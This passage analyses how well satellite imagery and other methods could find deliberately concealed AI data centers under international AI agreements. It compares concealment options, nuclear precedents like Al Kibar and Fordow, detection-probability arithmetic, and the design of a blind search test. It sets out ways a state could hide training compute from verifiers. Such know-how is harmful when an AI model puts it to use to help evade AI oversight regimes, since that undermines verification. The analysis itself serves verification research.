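Analysts have tested the methods described so far on data centers whose owners made little effort to hide them, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a deliberately disguised one. Conclusions about hidden sites therefore rest on physical limits, arguments in the literature about AI agreements, and experience with secret nuclear facilities.

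An operator can conceal a data center's existence or only its purpose. Concealing its existence is harder, because construction disturbs the ground and the facility must release its heat. The table below lists the main kinds of concealment, drawing on published arguments and inferences from ordinary engineering.

| Concealment | Signs lost or weakened | Signs that remain | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
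| Plain industrial exterior | Chillers, generators, open substation | Openings for air, power supply, heat, construction | Less efficient cooling, extra building work |
| Place inside a larger industrial complex | Separate power line, distinctive heat and traffic | New buildings, power use that does not match output | Dependence on the host's power, land and staff |
| Many small sites | Size, large cooling equipment, new grid connections | Chip purchases, links between sites, people who know | Slower or costlier training, duplicated equipment |
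| Underground | Halls and most equipment | Tunnel entrances, excavated rock, power supply, warm air or water | Excavation and a longer build |
| Underwater | Halls, cooling equipment, most of the surface heat | Shipyard work, cable laying, repair visits, sound | Specialized ships and vessels, very difficult repairs |

### Whether satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten claimed that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. If this held for hidden sites, an inspector who found no undeclared data centers in satellite images of a country could be fairly sure that it had none above 10 MW.

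The claim comes from a single data center classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of those four was a small university cluster.

These results don't show that the threshold is 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample evidently contained nothing between that and 10 MW, so the results would fit a threshold of 4 MW equally well. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites the classifier found. If there were ten, a classifier that recognizes only 74 percent of such sites would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding them all (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). They don't give a false-alarm rate either, so the classifier's value for a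 regional search is unknown.

An engineering argument supports the threshold. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s needs roughly 2,000 square meters of floor, and few buildings that small have a row of cooling towers, so the combination stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-meter container whose outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning.

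The argument explains why very small sites are hard to recognize, but it is weaker for large ones. Stargate Abilene cools buildings of about 103 MW with air-cooled chillers, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans. A row of cooling towers is also suspicious only next to a small building. It would look normal at a large factory, so a 10 MW data center there could go unrecognized even with all its equipment in plain view.

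Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They say the threshold comes from one analysis, and they assume no deliberate concealment. They cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their claim is best read as applying to ordinary data centers that someone has already photographed.

Ten megawatts will also not always correspond to 10,000 H100s. The amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on its power use, but the danger that an agreement would address depends on computing capacity. If a site had the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha, 10 MW of IT power would give it the capacity of about 50,000 H100s.

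### Ordinary exteriors and industrial surroundings

A builder can make a data hall look like a warehouse or factory and enclose the equipment that normally stands outside. Imagery then no longer shows the combination of cooling equipment, generators and substation that distinguishes a data center from similar-looking buildings.

Airflow is harder to conceal. Epoch AI argues that a large site's chillers are hard to hide because of their size, and the amount of air they need supports this. The 8,300 cubic meters of air per second that carry away 100 MW of heat would need about 1,700 square meters of intake openings, and the same area of exhaust openings, if the air passed through them at 5 meters per second. Openings that large would look odd on a warehouse, but a 10 MW site needs only a tenth of that area, which many factories have anyway.

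Enclosing the equipment with walls also restricts airflow and can send warm air back into the intakes, so the chillers use more electricity. Repairs become more awkward, and later expansion may require rebuilding the enclosure.

A searcher can check whether the activity at a building matches its apparent purpose. A supposed warehouse with few trucks, a large power connection and air vents that appear warm on several nights would deserve a closer look. Images taken during construction may show equipment that the builder later enclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests using the records of companies that supply data centers as evidence, because such sites need many specialized components besides chips.

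Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest way to conceal a data center. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff attract no attention, and construction looks like any other. This is plausible, but they make the comparison at the end of a study of underwater sites and do not test it. They also note that such a building may be easier to detect once finished.

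Putting a data center inside a larger industrial complex hides more of the evidence, because steelworks, refineries and chemical plants already have heavy power lines, cooling towers, hot equipment and constant traffic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions power plants as a possible location, because a data center there could take electricity before it reaches the public grid.

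Suppose a power plant generates 1,000 MW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency. It burns fuel at a rate of 2,500 MW and releases 1,500 MW as waste heat. A data center on the site that uses 100 MW of the plant's electricity adds only about 7 percent to the heat, far too little to stand out in a thermal image. But the grid then receives 100 MW less than the plant generates. A searcher who estimates the plant's output from its fuel deliveries and compares it with grid data might notice the difference. At a factory, the equivalent clue would be power use that rises while production stays the same.

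Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent checks, so electricity use could still expose a building that looks normal from above. This works for a data center disguised as a warehouse, but much less well for one inside an aluminum smelter or a power plant, where both the equipment and the electricity use would seem ordinary.

The host also limits the builder, because the host must have spare power or give up some production, and its workers may notice a new building they cannot enter. Images taken over time can show when that building appeared and whether new cooling equipment came with it.

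An undeclared AI site could hide even among ordinary data centers. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70 percent confidence interval). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount because it missed many companies' private data centers and Chinese sites. The estimate also predates much of the recent construction boom, so the number is probably considerably higher today.

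Other large electricity users can also be mistaken for AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Recognizing that a building is full of computers is therefore not enough to identify it as an AI data center, because images do not show what kind of computers are inside.

### Many small sites

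An operator could divide the computing among many small sites instead of hiding one large one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect a government that already had the chips could hide each cluster, because many existing data centers have enough power and none of the sites would need an unusual grid connection.

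The cost of dividing a training run among distant sites depends on how well the run works over the links between them, which are usually slower than links within a building. Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site work for longer before it shares its results. Scher and Thiergart assume, without measurements, that dividing a run among 20 sites might make it 30 percent more expensive, which a determined government could afford. They expect the method to work at large scale, based on small academic experiments and Google's use of several data centers for Gemini. But Google had its own fast network between those data centers and no need to hide it.

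Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers are too obscure to appear in public databases, even when nobody is hiding them. If searchers miss undisguised 50 MW sites, they are unlikely to find disguised 6 MW ones from images.

Some proposed rules would require finding even smaller clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would require monitoring clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Such a cluster would draw about 20 kW at the power use Scher and Thiergart assume. Satellites probably couldn't distinguish that load from the rest of an office building's.

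A searcher who cannot see the buildings can still look for the chips and the people. Splitting a project across twenty sites takes more staff than using one, so more people know about the project, and each site is another chance to find part of it. A discovered site may also have records of its connections to the others. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them, while also monitoring data center construction.

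Chip records so far do little to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that most of the remaining 4.5 million have traceable owners too. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would need about 1.3 GW, more than the IT power of the largest known site.

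### Underground sites

Putting a data center underground hides the halls and most of the equipment, but digging leaves waste rock. Building a site for 10,000 H100s, with a floor of 2,000 square meters and a ceiling 10 meters high, means removing 20,000 cubic meters of rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a pile 5 meters high would cover 6,000 square meters, or 60 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. For 100,000 H100s, the pile would cover about 600 pixels. Tunnel entrances, access roads and new power lines are also signs of an underground site.

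These signs show that someone is digging, but road tunnels, mines and military storage sites produce them too. If the site is in an existing mine, the waste rock may be decades old. Teague and colleagues consider mines and excavated caverns more practical than the seabed because technicians can reach the computers.

The rock cannot absorb the heat for long. Once temperatures have settled, the heat that flows through rock is:

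- Heat flow per square meter = thermal conductivity × temperature difference ÷ distance

Rock typically has a conductivity of 3 watts per meter per degree Celsius, so a temperature drop of 20°C over 10 m moves 6 watts through each square meter. Removing 10 MW by conduction would take about 1.7 square kilometers of rock surface, almost 300 times the area of the cavern's walls, floor and ceiling. The operator therefore has to carry the heat out in air or water.

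An air outlet has to be about 10 m across to remove the 10 MW if the air warms by 10°C and flows at 10 meters per second. It would appear as a warm spot in a sharp thermal image at night. Water can carry the same heat through a much smaller pipe, and a river or the sea then dilutes it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because their heat is hard to mask, but also lists underground construction and the release of heat into a large body of water as ways to avoid detection. Both points are right, because the operator has to release the heat somewhere but can do so far from the computers, or spread it so thinly that a camera cannot distinguish it from natural variation.

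Sensors on the ground can also pick up sound, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from fans and compressors. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, though these may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that ground sensors must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

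For the builder, the main costs are excavation, ventilation and time. A long build also gives satellites more opportunities to record it.

### Underwater sites

A few companies have put servers in sealed containers on the seabed, where cold water removes the heat. Microsoft's largest experiment ran 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 and drew 240 kW. The company ended the project in 2024. A partly submerged facility off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

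Teague and colleagues asked whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s underwater. They estimate that such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 containers of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater container has reached 2 MW, so the scenario goes well beyond current practice.

Heat, the most obvious sign of a data center on land, is weak at sea because moving water dilutes it. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming as:

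- Warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 m wide that releases 200 MW of heat into a current of 0.17 meters per second would warm the water by about 0.3°C if the heat mixes over a depth of 10 m. Sea surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in fairly stable waters, and coastal currents are usually faster than in this example. In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm surface layer mixes little with the water below. Thermal images are therefore useful mainly for lakes and sheltered bays.

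The comparison with natural variation may slightly understate how detectable the warming is. Much of that variation affects a whole stretch of coast at once, while a data center would warm the same small patch every day. Averaging many images and comparing the patch with its surroundings could reveal a difference smaller than 0.3°C. However, the formula assumes that all the heat reaches the surface layer, and some may stay below. Tides would also move the warm patch around.

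One study used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 km through the sea. But that plume entered the water at the surface in one place and carried roughly 60 times the heat of a 200 MW data center, because nuclear plants typically release about twice as much heat as electricity. Teague and colleagues also doubt that HotSat-2 would help. It captures fine detail but lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct sea temperatures for water vapor. The correction matters less for finding a warm patch within one image than for measuring its exact temperature.

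Sound can be detected from farther away than heat. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply, and the hum passes into the water. Teague and colleagues estimate a combined source level of 127 to 147 decibels on the scale used underwater, and assume that a sensor needs about 75 decibels to pick the tone out of the background. The tone would therefore be detectable until it had lost 52 to 72 decibels. In shallow water, the loss in decibels is roughly 15 times the logarithm of the distance in meters, which gives a detection range of about 3 to 60 km.

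Because the seabed absorbs more sound than this simple formula assumes, they estimate a detection range of about 5 to 20 km. The lower figure seems slightly high, since the formula gives only 3 km for the quietest case even before the extra losses. Either way, the sensor would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. The American network that listens for submarines would help little, because it relies on a deep layer of water where sound travels unusually far, and existing underwater data centers are less than 40 m deep.

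A hum would also not identify a data center, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms produce similar tones. A single offshore wind turbine can be louder than the estimated noise of the whole cluster. An underwater vehicle with sonar could show the containers in a few passes, but its operator would need permission to enter or a high tolerance for risk. An agreement could grant this access, or let the parties install permanent microphones on each other's coasts.

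An underwater site is easiest to detect during construction. Teague and colleagues count about 60 ships worldwide that can lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy cables such a cluster would need. Most large ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot those that switch off their transmitters. The containers must withstand water pressure or hold a special cooling fluid, and Teague and colleagues assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could build the pressure-resistant kind. Microsoft's container was about 12 m long, so dozens of similar ones in a shipyard would be easy to see in an image with 50 cm resolution.

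These signs have limits too. A cable laid before monitoring began would attract no attention, and a new one might pass for a wind farm connection. If shipyards learn to mass-produce the containers for commercial customers, an order for a hidden site will stand out less.

Maintenance could also reveal a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Software can often move work from a failed machine to a spare, so most interruptions would not require a ship. But technicians often fix network faults by cleaning or reconnecting cables, which they can't do on the seabed. The operator would have to install many spare parts in advance or bring containers to the surface, where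 satellites might see the ships at work.

For these reasons, Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site much less likely than an underground or disguised one. A government would choose it only if it valued secrecy far above cost and speed. Once running, though, an underwater site could be harder to find than either alternative.

### What happened at Al Kibar and Fordow

Two secret nuclear projects show how analysts combined images with other evidence. Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001. American intelligence officials said in an April 2008 briefing that reports of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea had led them to search images of the region. They found a large building but could not tell what it was for. They used older images to work out when construction had begun.

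In 2007, about six years after construction began, photographs taken on the ground revealed the building's purpose. They showed the interior and a reactor that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Plain walls and a roof had hidden the reactor's shape from above, and there was no cooling tower because the reactor was to use river water. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007. About seven weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified it in commercial satellite images after press reports narrowed down the location.

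Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. American officials said they had been watching the site for years and had combined several kinds of intelligence, most of which they did not describe.

Iran said that it started the enrichment project at Fordow in the second half of 2007, in tunnels originally meant as shelters. The IAEA then examined commercial satellite images and found construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images showed that work at the site began before the date Iran gave for the project, but not what the earlier tunnels were for. The public learned of the plant two to seven years after work began, depending on which date counts as the start. Governments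 knew sooner, but it is not public when they became confident of its purpose.

In both cases, satellites had recorded the construction long before outsiders could explain it. A hidden data center would probably pose the same problem. An image might show a large new building or a tunnel, but outsiders might need a supplier's records, an intercepted message or an employee's account to learn what was inside. Archived images would then help to check that information.

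A data center's energy use should make it easier to find than the reactor at Al Kibar or the enrichment plant at Fordow. The reactor was designed to produce around 25 MW of heat and never started operating. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which together need very little power compared with a large data center. Neither case tested whether searchers would notice a secret site that continuously released 100 MW of heat.

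In other ways, a data center is harder to identify. Al Kibar was a strange building in an almost empty desert, whereas a disguised data center could be one of thousands of industrial buildings near a city. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, while a data hall would leave nothing comparable once its operator removed the chips. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at Al Kibar in 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins.

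A delay of six years would also matter more for AI. Builders at Abilene went from bare land to the first working building in 16 months, and a training run can take a few months. A search as slow as the one for Al Kibar might not find the building until the operator had trained several generations of models. Both nuclear sites are known only because someone found them, so they don't show how many secret projects escape discovery.

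## Estimating the odds that a hidden facility is found

Nobody has measured the chance of finding a secret data center, because nobody can count the ones that satellites have missed. Simple arithmetic can still show what that chance depends on and how much it could rise with better software. The percentages in the next three subsections are invented for illustration.

### From an image to an identification

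Three things have to happen before imagery exposes a site. A satellite has to photograph it at a useful moment and resolution, a person or program has to flag the place as suspicious, and an analyst has to recognize it as an AI data center. The overall chance is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

- Chance of finding the site = chance of a useful image × chance of a flag × chance of a correct identification

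Suppose these chances are 90, 50 and 67 percent while the site is under construction. Their product is 30 percent, so searchers would usually miss the site even though satellites would nearly always photograph it. Images of Al Kibar were in archives for years before outsiders knew what the site was.

Machine analysis mainly raises the chance that a photographed site is flagged. If software flagged every photographed site, the overall chance of finding a facility would rise to only 60 percent, because analysts would still fail to identify a third of the flagged sites. Software that flagged 80 percent of photographed sites would give the same overall chance if better evidence also raised the chance of identification to 83 percent. A program can flag more real sites by flagging more sites overall, but the false alarms would then take up time that analysts need for identification.

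### Several chances over a site's life

Searchers can look for a site during construction, when it connects to the grid, and once it is running. Suppose the chances of finding it at these stages are 30, 20 and 20 percent. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, which leaves a 55 percent chance of finding the site. If machine analysis doubles the chance during construction to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to 74 percent.

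The improvement is larger if only early discoveries count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for warnings before a country has gained any meaningful advantage from a violation. In this example, the chance of finding the site before it starts running rises from 44 to 68 percent.

But the checks are probably not independent, because a builder who makes a data hall look like a factory may fool searchers at all three stages. In the extreme case, any disguise that defeats the construction check also defeats the other two, so they add nothing. The chance of finding the facility is then 30 percent, or 60 percent with machine analysis. Both figures are lower than if the checks were independent, but machine analysis makes a bigger difference because it improves the only check that contributes.

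The last column of the table shows what searchers should conclude if they initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a region contained one hidden site, then searched it and found nothing.

| Relationship between the checks | Chance during construction | Total chance of finding the site | Chance that a hidden site exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 55% | 10% |
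| Independent | 60%, with machine analysis | 74% | 6% |
| One disguise defeats all three | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| One disguise defeats all three | 60%, with machine analysis | 60% | 9% |

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose half of all hidden sites are perfectly disguised, and searchers find the other half at rates of 60, 40 and 40 percent. The average rates are still 30, 20 and 20 percent, but the total is 43 percent instead of 55. Better software that helped find only the poorly disguised half could not raise the total above 50 percent.

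### One large site or ten small ones

Dividing the computing among several sites makes each one harder to recognize but gives searchers more targets. If searchers have an independent 15 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80 percent, compared with 55 percent for a single large site. Splitting into ten would reduce the risk that any site is found only if the chance for each were below about 8 percent. For the 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example, it would have to be below 4 percent.

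Searchers who find one site may still miss most of the project. If a project were split evenly across ten sites, each with a 15 percent chance of being found, searchers would find 1.5 sites on average and have only a 1 percent chance of finding five or more. An operator who lost one site would keep 90 percent of the computing capacity, unless records or network connections there led investigators to the others.

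Ten sites with the same design may also share the same weaknesses. If searchers would recognize either all of them or none, the chance of finding any is back to 15 percent. An operator would therefore have to choose between repeating one good disguise, which risks exposing every site at once, and using several, which makes it more likely that at least one fails.

### What Epoch AI's coverage measures

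The best-known real figure that resembles a detection rate is the share of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database. It rose from 15 percent in November 2025 to 45 percent a year later (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 78 percent). The earlier figure, quoted by 404 Media, is a share of the capacity chip makers had delivered, while the later one, from Epoch AI, is a share of deployed capacity. Chips waiting in a warehouse are delivered but not deployed, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

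Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news, social media or other databases before it looks at images, so neither figure measures the chance that satellites would find a site. An operator hiding a data center would first try to prevent announcements and news coverage.

In another respect, the 45 percent figure understates what searchers could find. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, so the missing 55 percent includes sites it never looked for. The increase from 15 percent partly reflects how many sites the team has had time to study, so it does not show that searches became three times as effective.

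The figure also measures computing capacity, not the number of sites. If a region had one data center of 900 MW and nine of 11 MW, all with the same chips, someone who found only the largest would cover 90 percent of the capacity but 10 percent of the sites. That might be reassuring under an agreement that limits total computing capacity, but the nine missing sites would be the problem under one that prohibits small clusters.

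The coverage figure shows that a research organization working mostly from public sources can locate a large share of the world's AI computing capacity when owners are not trying to hide it, but it gives no information about how likely a deliberately hidden facility is to be found.

### Published estimates for covert projects

There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that imagery would reveal a particular hidden data center. The closest estimates are of how many chips a country could secretly divert. One comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, known for its AI forecasts, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

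A reader's comment on a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, quotes the estimate from a supplement to the scenario. China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before an agreement starts and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site.

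This figure estimates how much computing capacity could escape a given standard of evidence. It is not a detection rate, which would give the likelihood that searchers find a particular site. Unambiguous evidence is a high standard, since the United States might have strong suspicions long before it had proof. According to a reply to the comment, the 1.5 million figure does not yet account for detection, so the project could still be discovered later.

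The estimate depends heavily on judgment. AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. It expects that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, states that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the upper end of the range for diversion, so this is a fairly cautious version of the estimate. Most of the chips would be in giant data centers, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips. The estimate therefore relies on sales records and government powers at least as much as on satellites.

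Outside researchers have fallen far short of 98.5 percent. Epoch AI's search for chip owners covered 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company. Governments that could demand customer records would presumably do better, but a determined government could falsify its own records.

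A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centers housing only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no identified building. Images are most useful for closing this gap, since they can help locate buildings missing from sales records.

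### Imagery beside other evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats satellite and aerial imagery as one of ten methods. It groups imagery with whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, because a country can use all five without the permission of the country it suspects. Three other methods involve inspections, and two require special features in the chips. The paper compares the combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others.

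Another detection method adds more when it doesn't fail in the same cases as the existing ones. Suppose again that one disguise can defeat all three image checks, so that imagery has a 30 percent chance of finding the site. If insiders independently have a 40 percent chance of exposing it, the total rises to 58 percent. These hypothetical insiders would help almost as much as software that doubled the chance of finding the site during construction.

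Some evasion methods weaken several detection methods at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists a different way around each of ten detection methods, such as using shell companies to avoid financial monitoring or locally made chips to avoid customs. But a data center inside a power plant could escape both energy monitoring and imagery, and a government could use shell companies and local chips at the same time. The ten methods therefore don't provide ten independent chances of finding a hidden facility.

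*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats images more narrowly, as one way to choose suspect sites for inspectors to visit. Inspections improve identification, the last step and the one where images are weakest. In the construction example, if inspections raised the chance of a correct identification from 67 to 95 percent, the overall chance would rise from 30 to 43 percent with the same images and software.

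Inspections require consent, which governments may refuse. According to War on the Rocks, a site about defense and foreign policy, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, satellites can operate without any cooperation, while aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs help from utilities.

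An agreement could make hidden data centers easier to detect by satellite. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. A similar rule for AI could forbid operators from enclosing cooling equipment or building data centers underground. A suspicious enclosure would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not first have to prove what was inside.

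Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to monitoring data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the chips, while hundreds of data centers are large enough to require attention. Some of those data centers may run classified government networks, which no country would readily open to inspectors. For domestic regulation, where the people being regulated have fewer ways to deceive the regulator, Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centers may be enough.

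If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, searchers would only need to find chips that were already hidden when it began. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about detection in general, and it applies to imagery too. The search would be hardest at the start, when archived images from before the agreement would be especially valuable. As the hidden chips aged and failed, the operator would have no legal way to replace them.

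*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is optimistic that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. It proposes installing verification hardware in data centers and building a shared data center that both sides trust. These measures would show what declared data centers are doing but would not locate undeclared ones. They could still help a search, because searchers could rule out every verified building.

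Human sources can reveal what a building is for, as they did at Al Kibar. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rules. One precedent is an American program that rewards people who report financial fraud. It paid $83 million to three whistleblowers whose reports of Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Employees of a secret state project would face much greater danger, and their government could stop them from contacting anyone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore suggests regular in-person interviews, while *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes anonymous reporting channels and sting operations that offer researchers fake jobs on covert projects.

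### Whether scale can be hidden

The case that a hidden facility would be found starts with the size of today's largest sites, which Astral Codex Ten compares to small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity. War on the Rocks calls computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centers and their power sources are visible infrastructure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also cites the number of people involved. Top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and the draft treaty's notes say a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort involving many researchers and chips.

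Optimists can argue that an agreement would work, at least for a while, even if searchers missed some small sites. AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold reduction in computing capacity would make an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower (80 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 8). According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But this argument relies on a model of AI progress that nobody can yet test, and the group says its estimate of the slowdown is uncertain.

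One reason for skepticism is that a violation may not require a large site. An operator could split the computing among ordinary-looking buildings or wait until it needed less. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. They also cite an annual increase of about 1.6 times in chip performance per watt.

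By Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, a training run on 100,000 H100s would need about 120 MW. At these two rates, the power needed to train an equally capable model would fall to 10 MW in a little over two years if the operator kept the same chips and only the algorithms improved, or in about 19 months if the operator could also buy the newest chips.

Both times could be too short. An agreement would restrict chip sales and might also restrict research, which would slow the improvement in algorithms. According to the draft treaty's notes, legal restrictions would greatly hamper secret projects, even though much about current AI development is public. The calculation also assumes a fixed level of capability. Operators with more computing capacity could use the same algorithms to train better models, so a small hidden site might reproduce an earlier leading model but still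 lag behind the current best.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Scher and Thiergart describe a concentration of 100,000 H100s as likely detectable, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that a deal requiring no trust becomes impossible once dangerous AI can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware. They differ mainly on how soon that will happen. Imagery can do much of the detection if the dangerous activity requires hundreds of megawatts for another decade, but if it soon requires only a few, even a perfect detector of large sites would miss it.

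Optimists about detection have the better argument for a site of several hundred megawatts, because hiding its construction, power supply and heat all at once would be very difficult, while skeptics have the better argument for a 5 MW cluster in an existing building. For sites between these sizes, where disguise is feasible but costly, there is almost no direct evidence for either side.

### What a fair test would look like

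Researchers could start with a blind search. The organizers would choose several regions and use permits, utility records and visits to list every large data center in them, without showing the searchers the list. The searchers would get only images and a map of each region's boundary, without news, permits or company statements. Some regions should contain no large data centers, so that searchers could not assume there was one to find.

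By a fixed date, each team would submit a list of suspected sites with a probability for each. The organizers would record how many real sites the team found, how large they were, how long after groundbreaking the team found them, and how many false alarms it raised. For each missed site, they would also check whether the team had no useful image, the software failed to flag the site, or analysts failed to identify it correctly. They would need this breakdown to decide whether to buy more images, improve the software or train more analysts.

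Prior knowledge could spoil the test. An experienced analyst might remember a famous campus, and a multimodal model might have been trained on news articles that gave its location. The organizers should favor little-known sites and projects that started after the model's training ended. They could compare analysts working alone with analysts using software, giving both the same time and budget.

Even a moderately large test would leave some uncertainty. If searchers found 30 of 50 withheld sites, the measured rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. That would distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 30 percent chance, but not from a 50 percent chance.

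Following the same sites through construction, grid connection and operation would also show whether the checks tend to miss the same sites. Suppose searchers missed 35 of the 50 sites during construction, and the grid check normally found 20 percent of sites. If the checks were independent, the grid check should find about seven of those 35. If it found only one or none, that would be strong evidence that the same features had hidden the sites from both checks. The organizers could then give the searchers power data, chip records or a simulated tip, and measure how many more sites each helped them find.

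This would test deliberate concealment only if some of the sites were disguised. Converted factories, indoor substations and Amazon's halls without visible fans would make a useful intermediate test, because their designs accidentally hide some of the usual signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for red-team exercises, in which one group tries to evade a verification system and another tries to catch it.

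A realistic exercise could use electric heaters in a disguised hall to produce the same heat as servers, without the expensive chips. Everything except servers and networks costs an average of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI, so a 10 MW hall would cost about $120 million, although disguising an existing building would probably be cheaper. Two governments negotiating an agreement could each prepare a few such decoys on their own territory and let the other side search for them. They would learn how well their methods worked against those disguises, but a government that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to keep its best disguise out of the exercise.
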